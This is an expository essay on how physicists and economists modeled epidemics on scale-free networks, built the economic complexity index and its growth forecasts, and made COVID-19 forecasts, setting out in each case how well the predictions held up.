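The 2001 article showed only that the threshold is zero for an exponent of 3. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived the general formula soon afterward in *Immunization of complex networks*. The threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the reciprocal of May and Anderson's variance formula, m + σ²/m. The 2001 article cited two textbooks on epidemic models but not May and Anderson. The new result was that for exponents between 2 and 3, the threshold falls to zero as the network grows, because the average number of links stays finite while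 the average of the squares grows without limit.

Suppose the exponent is 2.5, every node has at least 3 links, and the best-connected node has K. If we treat k as a continuous variable, the integrals for ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ are proportional to 1/√3 − 1/√K and √K − √3, and their ratio simplifies to

λc = 1/√(3K)

The threshold is about 0.058 if K is 100 and 0.0058 if K is 10,000. If every node had the average number of links, which is between seven and nine in these networks, the threshold would be above 0.11 in both cases.

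The result also offered an answer to the puzzle of the viruses, because it meant that infections could persist at low levels over a wide range of spreading rates. In an infinite network with an exponent of 3 and at least 3 links per node, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), or about 7 percent at a spreading rate λ of 0.1, a quarter of a percent at 0.05, and one node in nine million at 0.02. But Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had no data on the network through which people passed on infected disks and e-mail attachments, and assumed that it resembled the Internet.

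### Finite populations

Robert May, by then a specialist in epidemiology, and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that the number of contacts per person has a maximum in any finite population, so the average of its square is finite and the epidemic threshold is above zero. The review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits them with making this point first.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, accepted the correction and calculated how much it matters. For an exponent of 3 and at least three links per node, the threshold in a network of N nodes is about 2/(3 ln N). This gives 0.048 for a million nodes and 0.032 for a billion, compared with 0.167 if every node had the average of six links. For an exponent of 2.5, even a network of 10,000 nodes has a threshold of about 0.015.

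The threshold exists but can be very low. The last figure, however, is based on the assumption that only population size limits the number of contacts. In a town of 10,000, the best-connected person would then have about 1,400 contacts through which the infection could pass, which is hard to imagine for a sexually transmitted disease. Whether the warning applies to a real disease depends on how many contacts people have.

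### The Swedish sex survey

*The Web of Human Sexual Contacts*, published in *Nature* in 2001, reported that the number of sexual partners followed a power law in a 1996 survey of 2,810 Swedes. Two Stockholm sociologists, Fredrik Liljeros and Christofer Edling, wrote it with coauthors including Luís Amaral and Eugene Stanley, two of the physicists behind the inverse cubic law. For partners in the past year, the exponent was 3.5 for women and 3.3 for men, according to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. The lifetime figures in *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) correspond to exponents of 3.1 for women and 2.6 for men.

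In their immunization paper, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani cited the survey as evidence that sexually transmitted diseases spread through a network with "virtually infinite heterogeneity". They concluded that the mean and variance of the number of partners were poor indicators. But the one-year exponents are above 3, so the variance is finite. Only the men's lifetime exponent is clearly below 3, and a lifetime count includes partners from decades ago, whom someone with gonorrhea today cannot infect.

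The physicists' own theory gives a threshold in this range, since Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had found in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* that one reappears for exponents above 3. If everyone has at least one partner and the exponent is 3.5, their formula gives a threshold of 0.33, compared with 0.6 if everyone had the average number of partners. In this example, differences in the number of partners roughly halve the threshold but do not remove it.

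In 2003 the anthropologist James Holland Jones and the statistician Mark Handcock challenged both the fit and its use for policy. If the threshold were zero, condoms and faster treatment could reduce an infection but never eliminate it, and health workers would have to reach the most active people to do so. If the variance is finite, measures that make transmission less likely can eliminate the infection.

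Liljeros and his colleagues replied in *Distributions of number of sexual partnerships have power law decaying tails*. They accepted that the variance is finite, but argued that a power law fitted the number of partners women had in the past year much better than the Yule distribution did. They also argued that any epidemic threshold would be very small, because the variance is much larger than the mean.

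Sweden's own history suggests that the threshold was large enough to matter. Reported gonorrhea cases there fell from almost 40,000 in 1970 to a few hundred in 1996, the year of the survey. But Swedish doctors had traced and treated patients' partners, which tends to reach the most sexually active people, so the decline does not show that general measures would have been enough.

### A proof against the approximation

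The mathematicians Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) showed that physicists had set the epidemic threshold too high in one case, whereas epidemiologists thought they had set it too low. *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* studies the SIS model on random networks with exponents above 3, where the mean-field equation gives a positive threshold. Chatterjee and Durrett remarked that physicists "seem to regard this as an established fact", but proved that the threshold is zero. However small λ is, in a large enough network the infection persists for a time that grows almost exponentially with the number of nodes.

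Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) explained the physical reason in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a hub has 100 neighbors. While infected, the hub infects about ten of them. Each has roughly a one in ten chance of infecting the hub again after it recovers, so on average about one of them does. A hub with more than 1/λ² neighbors can therefore keep an infection going with its neighbors alone and pass it to the rest of the network. In any power-law network, the largest hub gains neighbors as the network grows, so the threshold falls to zero. The mean-field equation misses this because it replaces a hub's particular neighbors with an average.

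The reinfection loop requires people who can catch the disease more than once. In the SIR model, where people recover with lasting immunity, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated networks with an exponent of 4.5 and found a threshold close to the mean-field value of 0.31. They also wrote that the zero SIS threshold is of limited interest to epidemiologists because real contacts change quickly. A hub cannot be reinfected by people it no longer has contact with.

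The original result is more robust for exponents between 2 and 3. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* extends it to infinite networks in which hubs link mainly to other hubs or mainly to nodes with few links.

### How common scale-free networks are

*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested how often real networks are scale-free, applying the stricter fitting procedure that Clauset had helped develop to 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Ten percent met the paper's "strong" standard, which requires a power law to be plausible, have an exponent between 2 and 3, and fit at least as well as other curves. Four percent met the strongest standard, and 49 percent showed no evidence of a power law at all. A log-normal curve, which has a finite variance, fitted as well or better in 88 percent of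 cases. Social networks, the kind that matter for human disease, were at best weakly scale-free.

Some physicists thought the test too strict for networks of limited size. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares differently sized random samples of nodes from the same network, and finds that many networks change with size as a scale-free network should. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thought clearer terminology could settle much of the controversy. Work on the fitting methods continues with *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026), which concerns the bias that remains when a program chooses where the power law begins.

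The exact shape of the contact distribution often matters less to an epidemic than the few people with very many contacts. In 2022, mpox spread around the world, mainly among men who have sex with men. Akira Endo and his colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite variance, to British survey data on numbers of sexual partners. Their model showed how the most active men could sustain an outbreak that would be unlikely to persist in the rest of the population.

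A 2024 follow-up by the same group calculated that such an epidemic could peak after infecting fewer than 1 percent of these men, because the most sexually active would quickly become immune. In many countries the epidemic did peak after infecting between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. But men were also getting vaccinated, and about half of the men in one American survey said they had cut down on partners, so we can't conclude from the early peaks that immunity caused them.

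### Vaccinating the hubs

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's immunization paper compared vaccinating a network's nodes at random with vaccinating the best-connected nodes first. In simulations with a spreading rate λ of 0.25, vaccinating about 38 percent of nodes at random ended the infection if all nodes had similar numbers of links. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3, random vaccination would have to cover every node to work. In the simulated scale-free network, vaccinating the best-connected 16 percent was enough.

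Random vaccination looks more feasible under the finite-size formula, which puts the required coverage in a network of a million nodes at about 80 percent. Many childhood vaccination programs exceed that. The idea of targeting predates the physicists' work. Herbert Hethcote and James Yorke had argued in 1984 that a small, very active core group sustains gonorrhea, and the physicists credited Anderson and May with the general principle. The physicists added to this by showing how large the advantage of targeting becomes when the differences between nodes are extreme.

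Health workers rarely know who the hubs are. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed choosing people at random and vaccinating a random acquaintance of each. In the earlier population, one person in 19 has 20 partners a year and the others have one. A random choice finds the active person one time in 19, but a randomly chosen partner is that person 20 times in 38.

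In *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues reported that this method requires vaccinating about 20 to 25 percent of people, far fewer than random vaccination but more than perfect targeting. They found that asking people to name an acquaintance with more contacts than themselves worked almost as well as perfect targeting.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tested the underlying idea at Harvard during the 2009 flu epidemic. They followed randomly chosen students and the friends those students named, and the friends caught flu about two weeks earlier on average. This shows that named friends are more exposed, but not that vaccinating them would have stopped the epidemic. In 2022 British officials offered mpox vaccine first to men at highest risk, including those with many recent sexual partners. Doctors could identify these men directly, so they did not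 need the acquaintance method.

### Vespignani's global epidemic model

Vespignani's later work relied less on exponents and more on measured data. With Vittoria Colizza, Alain Barrat and Marc Barthelemy, he published a model in 2006 of how epidemics travel along the world's airline routes. Two specialists, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Rvachev and the American biostatistician Ira Longini, had already modeled in 1985 how the 1968 flu pandemic spread between 52 cities by air travel. The physicists' model covered thousands of airports and accounted for chance.

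The result led to the Global Epidemic and Mobility model, or GLEAM, which divides the world into more than 3,000 areas around airports. Within each area, people pass through stages such as susceptible, infected and recovered, as in Kermack and McKendrick's model, with the number who move each day drawn at random. Airline and commuting data determine how many people travel between areas, so the model does not need to assume that air traffic follows a power law.

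In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus spread from Mexico. Mexican case counts were unreliable, so Vespignani's group estimated R0 from the dates on which the virus reached other countries, and got about 1.75. The group forecast that the epidemic would peak in most of the Northern Hemisphere in October or November, well before the normal flu season. In 2012 it compared the forecasts with surveillance data from 48 countries and found good agreement on the timing of the peaks. Forecasts of how many people would fall ill were less reliable, because they depended on existing immunity and vaccination, which nobody could measure in time. The group evaluated its own forecasts, but it had published them before the peaks.

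The model also showed how long travel restrictions can delay the export of cases. If cases double every four days, cutting travel by 40 percent delays export by only about three days, and cutting it by 90 percent delays export by about 13, because the epidemic takes that long to grow tenfold. The group's simulations of the 2009 pandemic gave similar figures.

By then Vespignani was hardly an outsider. In 2014 he and Longini worked together on the risk that air travelers would carry Ebola out of West Africa. In 2023 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose his university, Northeastern, to lead one of the centers in its new outbreak forecasting network.

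## The economic complexity index and its growth forecasts, 2009–2026

César Hidalgo, like Vespignani, moved into another field from network physics. He did his doctorate under Albert-László Barabási, who made scale-free networks famous, and then went to Harvard, where he worked with Ricardo Hausmann, an economist and former planning minister of Venezuela. The project therefore included an economist from the start.

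Hausmann and two other economists had already argued that what a country exports affects how fast it grows. They rated each product by the incomes of the countries that export it, which is partly circular, because the products rich countries export then get high ratings by definition. Hidalgo and Hausmann found a way to rate countries and products from trade data alone.

### How the index works

Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, compared a country to a bucket of Lego pieces and its products to the models a child can build from them. The pieces are capabilities such as skills, roads and regulations. Nobody can count these capabilities directly, but trade records show which products each country exports.

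The first step is to decide which products count as a country's exports. A country has a revealed comparative advantage in a product if the product's share of the country's exports is at least as large as its share of world trade. If coffee makes up 5 percent of a country's exports and 1 percent of world trade, the country counts as a coffee exporter. Doing this for every country and product gives a table of ones and zeros. A country's diversity is the number of products it counts as exporting, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that count as exporting it.

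| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Country C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Neither number is enough alone. Few countries export raw diamonds, but Hidalgo, Hausmann and their coauthors point out in a later book, subtitled *Mapping Paths to Prosperity*, that Sierra Leone and Botswana export little else, so diamonds are rare for some reason other than the knowledge they require. The method therefore corrects each number with the other by averaging repeatedly.

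In the first round, each country gets the average ubiquity of its products, which is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, so A's exports are the rarest on average. Each product gets the average diversity of its exporters, which is 2 for product 1, 2.5 for product 2 and 3 for product 3. In the second round, each country gets the average of its products' scores, which is 2.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 2 for C.

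In the data for 2000, Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products. On average, 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, and 27.5 exported each of Pakistan's. The countries that exported the same products as Malaysia were also more diversified than those that exported the same products as Pakistan. Hidalgo and Hausmann concluded that Malaysia had more capabilities.

The averaging has an awkward feature. A and C were 2 points apart at the start and are 0.5 apart after two rounds, and with more rounds every country ends up with the same score. Later versions solve this with matrix algebra. Two rounds of averaging amount to multiplying the countries' scores by a matrix whose entry for countries c and c′ is

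W(c, c′) = (1/diversity of c) × Σ (1/ubiquity of p)

where the sum runs over the products p that both countries export. In the example, A's row is 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, B's is 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12, and C's is 1/3 three times.

An eigenvector is a list of scores that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector gives every country the same score, so it can't rank them. The second largest is 1/4, and its eigenvector gives scores of 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −2 for C. For A, multiplying by the matrix gives (11 × 1 − 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 2)/18 = 0.25, which is 1/4 of its score. The scores in this second eigenvector, usually standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, are the economic complexity index.

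Hidalgo and Hausmann found that the scores rose with income per person, and that countries whose scores were high for their income grew faster between 1985 and 2005. They argued that income drifts toward the level that a country's capabilities can support. The growth forecasts are all based on this gap between complexity and income.

### Fitness and the quarrel of 2017

In 2012 a group around Luciano Pietronero, a physicist in Rome, proposed a rival measure called Fitness. Andrea Tacchella, Pietronero and their colleagues objected to averaging. A country that adds a simple product to its exports can lower its average, although it has lost no capability. They therefore added up the complexity of a country's products. If F is a country's fitness and Q a product's complexity, then

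F = Σ Q, summed over the country's products

Q = 1 / Σ (1/F), summed over the product's exporters

with both lists rescaled after every round. The second formula makes a product's complexity depend mainly on its weakest exporter. *Enhancing countries' fitness with recommender systems on the international trade network* (2019) gives an example. If the exporters have fitness 10 and 15, the product's complexity is 6, but if they have 0.2 and 15, it is only 0.197. A product that a very poor economy can make is probably simple.

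Repeating the fitness calculation can drive one country's fitness toward zero relative to another's. If all three countries in the example start with a fitness of 1, C has 18 percent of A's fitness after one round, 8 percent after two and under 5 percent after three, and the percentage keeps falling. *A new and stable estimation method of country economic fitness* (2018) revised the formulas to prevent this.

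The two measures can rank the same country very differently. Fitness ranks China near the top because it exports so many products, while the index put it 29th in 2008. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) compared the methods and found that Fitness ranked both countries and products better.

In 2017 Hidalgo's group published an improved index, ECI+, and claimed that it predicted growth better than Fitness did. Pietronero's group argued in response, in "Why we like the ECI+ algorithm", that ECI+ was mathematically the same as Fitness. Hidalgo's group conceded that it had overlooked how close the two were. It then tested 729 variants of the index and reported that over 28 percent had at least 90 percent of the best one's predictive power. Pietronero's group answered again in *Economic Complexity* (2017), whose subtitle uses a Roman expression for winning an argument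 by making noise.

Hidalgo's group meant the 729 variants to show that it was easy to devise a rival to the original index. The variants also suggest that the formula the two groups disputed matters much less for predicting growth than the export data both used.

### Similarity and diversity

Hidalgo and Hausmann described their scores as measures of diversification. In 2014 Eric Kemp-Benedict showed that the index is orthogonal to diversity, which means that the sum of each country's index times its number of products is always zero. In the example, 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 0.

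*Interpreting Economic Complexity* (Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym, 2017; published in *Science Advances* in 2019) showed that the index places countries along a line so that those with similar exports are close together. Spectral clustering is a method for dividing a network into two balanced groups while cutting as few strong links as possible. If the links between countries measure how similar their exports are, the method's approximate solution is exactly the economic complexity index. The algebra doesn't determine which end of the line is the complex one, so analysts have to choose the sign.

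Orthogonal quantities can still be correlated, and among countries the index and diversity do rise together. But when Mealy and colleagues applied the index to employment in British local authorities, it rose with earnings and fell with industrial diversity. The top places included Tower Hamlets and the City of London, which specialize in finance and law. Across American states, the employment-based index rose with income and had no significant relation to the diversity of occupations.

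This undermines the usual explanation of the index more than its usefulness. Rich countries export similar things, mostly machinery and chemicals, and a measure of similarity detects this. But the index does not show that a poor country will become rich by making more kinds of things.

Hidalgo has since defended the original interpretation. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), which he wrote with a coauthor, builds a model in which countries are more likely to make a product if they have the capabilities it needs, and derives the index as an estimate of those capabilities. If the model is right, the index sorts countries by capability as well as by similarity.

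### Checking the first Atlas

The first big public test began in October 2011, when *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2011) forecast growth to 2020 for 128 countries. The researchers claimed their method was ten times more accurate than the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index at predicting growth over a decade. That comparison used past growth, and the forecasts were still untested.

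The table compares growth forecasts for eight countries with their actual growth. The countries come from the two ends of the alphabet, plus Brazil, the Atlas's worked example, so their results did not affect the selection. The first six forecasts are in OEC's *Atlas of Economic Complexity Part II*, an online copy of the country pages, and the last two are in the Harvard Growth Lab's copy. The actual figures are approximate, based on World Bank data, and end in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

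| Country | Forecast growth per person, 2009–2020 (% a year) | Actual, 2009–2019, to the nearest half point |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 3.05 | 3 |
| Algeria | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Angola | 0.54 | −1.5 |
| Argentina | 2.61 | 0.5 |
| Australia | 1.23 | 1 |
| Brazil | 2.73 | 0.5 |
| Zambia | 2.06 | 1.5 |
| Zimbabwe | 3.79 | 4 |

The Atlas's growth forecasts miss by about 1.0 percentage point on average. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 2014 that fast-growing countries usually fall back toward the world's long-run average, roughly 2 percent. Forecasting 2 percent for every country misses by about 1.6 points on average, so the Atlas did better, at least on this small sample.

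The Atlas's best forecast was for Angola. Oil had raised income per person there by about 5 percent a year in the decade before 2009, and extrapolating that growth would have produced a badly wrong forecast. The Atlas ranked Angola 127th of 128 countries because Angola exported almost nothing but oil.

The ten countries that the Atlas predicted would grow fastest also did well on average, with income per person growing by about 3.5 percent a year from 2009 to 2019. According to the press release, reposted on the archive site Monoskop, they were China, India, Thailand, Belarus, Moldova, Zimbabwe, Ukraine, Bosnia, Panama and Mexico. Growth was about 7 percent a year in China, about 5 in India and Moldova, and about 4 in Panama and Zimbabwe.

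The weak ones were Belarus at about 2 percent, Mexico at about 1 and Ukraine at less than 1. Hausmann had singled out these three in The Harvard Crimson (2011), saying that their high rankings were "contrary to most economic models". For these countries, at least, the conventional models were more accurate.

The Atlas also ranked countries by forecast total growth, which includes population growth. Eight of the top ten were African, led by Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. China wasn't on the list, but its economy grew by almost 8 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, faster than any of the ten. Ethiopia grew even faster, according to official figures, and was in neither top ten.

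### The list for 2025

Hausmann's research group, the Harvard Growth Lab, kept publishing forecasts. In 2017, its *New 2025 Global Growth Projections Predict China’s Further Slowdown* projected that over the decade to 2025 India would grow 7.7 percent a year and China 4.4 percent, and that Uganda's income per person would rise 4.5 percent a year. The researchers argued that China was slowing because its income had nearly caught up with its complexity.

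From 2015 to 2025, India grew by about 6 percent a year and China by about 5.5 percent. Uganda's income per person grew by less than 2 percent a year. The pandemic lowered all three figures, but it cannot explain why China grew faster than forecast.

In April 2017, the International Monetary Fund forecast that China's growth would slow gradually to 5.7 percent by 2022 and that India's would rise to 8.2 percent. The IMF's forecast for China was closer than the one based on economic complexity, and both forecasts for India were too high by nearly two percentage points.

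Harvard Growth Lab's *Southeast Asia Surging in CID’s New Global Growth Projections* ranked China 25th and Pakistan 7th for projected growth, but China has since grown faster than Pakistan. In *China, Indonesia, and Vietnam lead global growth for coming decade* (2023), the lab instead expected China to have the fastest growth per person of any country up to 2031.

### What export data leave out

Trade statistics count a product's full value as an export of the country that ships it, even when the parts were made elsewhere. In 2009 Chinese workers assembled iPhones that cost about $179 to make, but according to economists Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert, the assembly added only about $6.50 of that. A country that assembles imported parts can therefore look more capable than it is. This may be part of the trouble with Mexico, which ranked 20th in complexity in the first Atlas and exports cars and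 televisions that get much of their value from imported components.

Services are the most obvious gap in the data. Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) admitted in the second edition of the Atlas that their data omit tradable services and everything that a country doesn't export. Panama's growth came largely from its canal, construction and finance, so the Atlas was right about Panama even though its data left out much of what made the country grow. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016) added services to the goods data and argued that exporting more sophisticated services offers another route to growth.

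The forecasts also leave out future commodity prices. Brazil sells iron ore and soybeans, and its long boom ended when prices fell after 2011. Angola's income fell after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Hidalgo thought resource wealth only hides a lack of knowledge for a while, which fits Angola, but his view doesn't predict when the money will run out.

War and politics are even harder to forecast. Export data could not have predicted that Russia would seize Crimea and back a war in eastern Ukraine in 2014, although Ukraine's economy was barely growing even before that, in 2012 and 2013. Zimbabwe's forecast looks perfect in the table, but nearly all of the growth came by 2012, as the country recovered from hyperinflation. This partly supports the theory, because the collapse had pushed income far below what Zimbabwe's industries could once produce. The recovery then stalled, and the index includes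 no information about the government that had helped cause the collapse.

Many economists also doubt that the product mix is what matters. Daniel Lederman and William Maloney of the World Bank argued in 2012 that the evidence for favoring particular products was weak, and that how well a country makes its exports may matter more than which products it exports. Two countries can export the same kind of machine with very different quality and productivity, but the table of ones and zeros treats them alike.

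### Where growth is predictable

In "On the Predictability of Growth", a 2017 World Bank working paper, Matthieu Cristelli, Tacchella and Pietronero argued that forecasters should not expect the same accuracy everywhere. They plotted every country in every year as a point, with fitness on one axis and income per person on the other. To forecast a country's path, they looked at countries that had once been near the same point and followed where they went. Meteorologists have used the same method, looking for past days with similar weather.

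The forecast is fairly safe if the earlier countries all moved in the same direction, but a single number isn't justified if they scattered. The paths of high-fitness countries were mostly smooth, while those of poor, low-fitness countries went in all directions. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes four such regimes and contrasts the approach with the usual regressions, which fit one equation to all countries. On this view, the Atlas's African forecasts deserved the least confidence.

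In 2018 Tacchella, Pietronero and Dario Mazzilli reported in *Nature Physics* that a version of this method beat the IMF's five-year forecasts by more than 25 percent on the available data. Its errors were unrelated to the IMF's, so combining the two forecasts should improve accuracy. This is the physicists' strongest result on growth. But they tested the method on years that had already passed, and a modeler who knows what happened can choose a method that fits the outcome, even unintentionally.

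### Policy and recent tests

To help governments decide what to do next, Hidalgo and Hausmann offered a map called the product space, which links products that the same countries tend to export. OEC's *Atlas of Economic Complexity Part I* gives an example from 2008, when 17 countries exported wine, 24 exported grapes and 11 exported both. The strength of the link between wine and grapes is 11/24, or 0.46. Countries mostly move into products close to those they already make, so the Atlas advises governments to help firms enter nearby industries, especially complex ones.

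This is safer advice than telling a poor country to build aircraft, but it doesn't establish that a government can speed up the process. The Atlas says that the index is hard to manipulate through a narrow set of decisions. A government could still raise its country's score by subsidizing the assembly of imported electronics, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

Researchers continue to find that the index is associated with growth. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) fitted one equation to growth in 1999–2009 and 2009–2019, and found a significant effect of the index, alone and in combination with initial income. The second decade came after Hidalgo and Hausmann published their method, so the relationship did not disappear once people knew about it. But fitting both decades at once is a weaker test than using the first to forecast the second.

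*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) tested a different measure of capabilities against growth from 2006 to 2023 and found that it also helped predict growth after controlling for other factors. The measure generally scored highly developed economies lower than the index does. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) addressed another weakness, which is that the same countries usually determine both the product scores and the country scores. It estimated product scores from a random 80 percent of countries and country scores from the rest, then examined which countries grew fastest in each industry.

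The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a website that grew out of Hidalgo's group at MIT, now calculates separate versions of the index from trade, patents, research papers and software jobs. OEC says that the four together predict growth better than trade alone. Its *Economic Complexity Economic Growth Forecast (2032)* uses the trade, patent and research versions to forecast growth in 87 countries from 2022 to 2032.

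## COVID-19 forecasts by outsiders, 2020–2023

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic drew very large numbers of physicists, data scientists and economists into epidemic modeling. A forecast of next month's deaths can be checked in a month, rather than the decade it takes to check a growth forecast based on export data. Many of these modelers published predicted dates and death tolls that anyone could later compare with the outcome.

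### Offers of help

In April 2020, Julia Gog, a mathematical epidemiologist at Cambridge, published advice to these newcomers in *How you can help with COVID-19 modelling* (Gog 2020). She asked physicists not to rediscover results that disease modelers had known for decades, or send their first attempts at Kermack and McKendrick's model to their local epidemiologist, who already had many of them. She suggested that they sort through the many new preprints, work out why two models gave different results, explain the mathematics to the public or join an organized project.

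One of her examples was the fatality rate that many websites calculated by dividing deaths so far by confirmed cases so far. If cases double every five days and patients who die do so 15 days after their test, the deaths so far come from only an eighth of the confirmed cases, and the calculation makes the disease look far less deadly than it is. Missed mild cases have the opposite effect, making it look more deadly.

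The astrophysicist Roberto Trotta recalls in *The COVID diaries* (Trotta 2020) that he and his colleagues began their own attempt thinking they would "waltz in with a little machine learning magic". They found that the counts of cases and deaths, unlike measurements of galaxies, were incomplete and often wrong, and that the epidemiologists' models were far more sophisticated than anything physicists could invent in an afternoon on Zoom. Trotta thinks some of the physicists' work did harm, because it made scientists look divided and helped people who wanted to dismiss the disease.

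The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, tried to use such volunteers. Its scheme, Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), began in late March 2020 under Mike Cates, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Gog connected it to the government's committee of epidemic modelers. According to the University of Cambridge, the organizers wanted people who modeled traffic, financial markets or targeted advertising, because simulations of individual drivers or traders resemble simulations of individual patients.

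*RAMP* (2022), by EPCC, the Edinburgh computing center that handled the applications, counts 2,028 responses from 44 countries. RAMP offered 93 of them to the committee's modeling groups and 118 to other teams, so about nine in ten did not reach an established team through RAMP.

The volunteers who joined gave the specialists more than 15 person-years of work, according to Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative*. Much of it was rewriting, testing and speeding up existing programs, which required little knowledge of epidemics. Other volunteers reviewed preprints or built new models. Graeme Ackland, a physicist, and David Wallace wrote a program for estimating the reproduction number, and the Scottish government and the UK Health Security Agency adopted it. Ackland and his coauthors helped run RAMP, so their account is not independent,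 but the scheme followed Gog's advice and avoided most of the problems Trotta described.

### Levitt's forecasts

Michael Levitt, a Stanford structural biologist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in chemistry, tracked how fast the daily COVID-19 counts were growing, and on 1 February 2020 he told friends that the growth in China's deaths was slowing. About three weeks later he forecast a total of around 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths there, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. By 16 March China had reported 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, according to News 96.5.

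Levitt's forecast was less impressive than it looks, because when he made it China had already reported more than 75,000 of the 80,000 cases he predicted. His early observation that growth was slowing was better work. But the slowdown was the result of a severe lockdown, and his method could not predict whether other countries would impose one or what would happen when it ended.

Levitt then forecast that Israel would have no more than ten deaths. It had more than 800 by late August. On 25 July he wrote on Twitter that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks", with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The total on 25 August was about 178,000, only 5 percent above his limit, but his claim that the epidemic would be over was much further off. He admitted to UnHerd that about 5,000 more Americans than usual were still dying each week and that he should have given a range. In the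 same interview he said he did not expect a substantial winter wave. The American death toll passed 500,000 in February 2021.

### The Singapore end dates

*When Will COVID-19 End?* (Luo, 2020) describes a website that Luo's laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design launched on 18 April. Every day, the site fitted a version of the Kermack–McKendrick model to each country's case counts and calculated when the epidemic would end there. The Next Web reported the worldwide prediction in *AI model predicts the coronavirus pandemic will end in December* (2020). YugaTech reported that the model predicted 97 percent of all cases in the Philippines would occur before 12 May and the last one on 8 July.

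The Philippines had about 11,000 cases on 12 May, so the curve implied a final total of fewer than 12,000. The country had about 50,000 cases by 8 July and more than 470,000 by the end of the year.

This model, unlike a simple curve, had a mechanism, but it was the wrong one for the spring of 2020. In the basic Kermack–McKendrick model, an epidemic ends only because susceptible people run out. If a lockdown slows the cases instead, the model can fit the slowdown only if the number of people initially susceptible is set very low. The Bombay plague curve of 1927 had the same flaw. Luo's laboratory published results only for countries where the model fitted the data well, but a model with this flaw can still fit well.

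### The White House's cubic fit

On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily deaths with several forecasts and a dotted line labeled "cubic fit", which fell to zero by about 15 May. Kevin Hassett, an economist and former chairman of the council, had led the team behind it. KFF Health News quotes a *Washington Post* report that he had no background in infectious diseases. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reports that the curve came from a standard Excel function.

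The curve has the form

ln(deaths per day) = a + bt + ct² + dt³

where t is the date and a, b, c and d are fitted numbers. Far enough into the future, the t³ term outweighs the others. If d is negative, the right-hand side becomes hugely negative and predicted deaths go to zero. Run backward, the same formula has deaths exploding into the millions and billions in December 2019, as *Prediction is hard* points out. Nobody would believe the backward extrapolation, and the forward one has no better justification.

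The Council replied that curve fitting can "improve data visualization", according to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020). Jason Furman, who chaired the Council under President Obama, said, in remarks quoted by Vice, that its members had chosen the formula to get the result they wanted. Whatever their motive, they had drawn the line on the same chart as real forecasts, where readers would mistake it for one. About 10,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between 9 and 18 May, more than 1,000 a day.

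### Farr's law and the Institute's first model

The best-known curve fit came from public health researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which specializes in measuring how much illness and death each disease causes. Its first COVID-19 model, in March 2020, assumed that cumulative deaths in each place would follow an S-shaped curve, so daily deaths would follow a symmetrical bell curve. IHME estimated the bell's height, peak date and width partly from data on places where the epidemic had started earlier, such as Wuhan.

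The idea goes back to William Farr, a British medical statistician who noticed in 1840 that smallpox deaths rose and fell in a regular way. Under Farr's law, the ratio of each period's deaths to the previous period's changes by a constant factor. If deaths are 100, 200 and 320 in successive weeks, the ratios are 2 and 1.6, and the second ratio is 0.8 times the first. The next ratios are then 1.28, 1.02, 0.82 and 0.66, which give 410, 419, 344 and 225 deaths. The deaths follow a bell curve, and three successive counts are enough to predict the whole epidemic under the law, without any information about how the disease spreads.

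Specialists had already misapplied Farr's law once. In a 1990 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, the founder of the CDC's corps of disease investigators, fitted a bell curve to American AIDS cases from 1982 to 1987. The curve matched those cases closely and projected a peak in late 1988, few new cases by the mid-1990s and a total of about 200,000. By late 1995 doctors had reported more than 500,000. AIDS was spreading through several groups at different speeds, and its decline did not have to mirror its rise.

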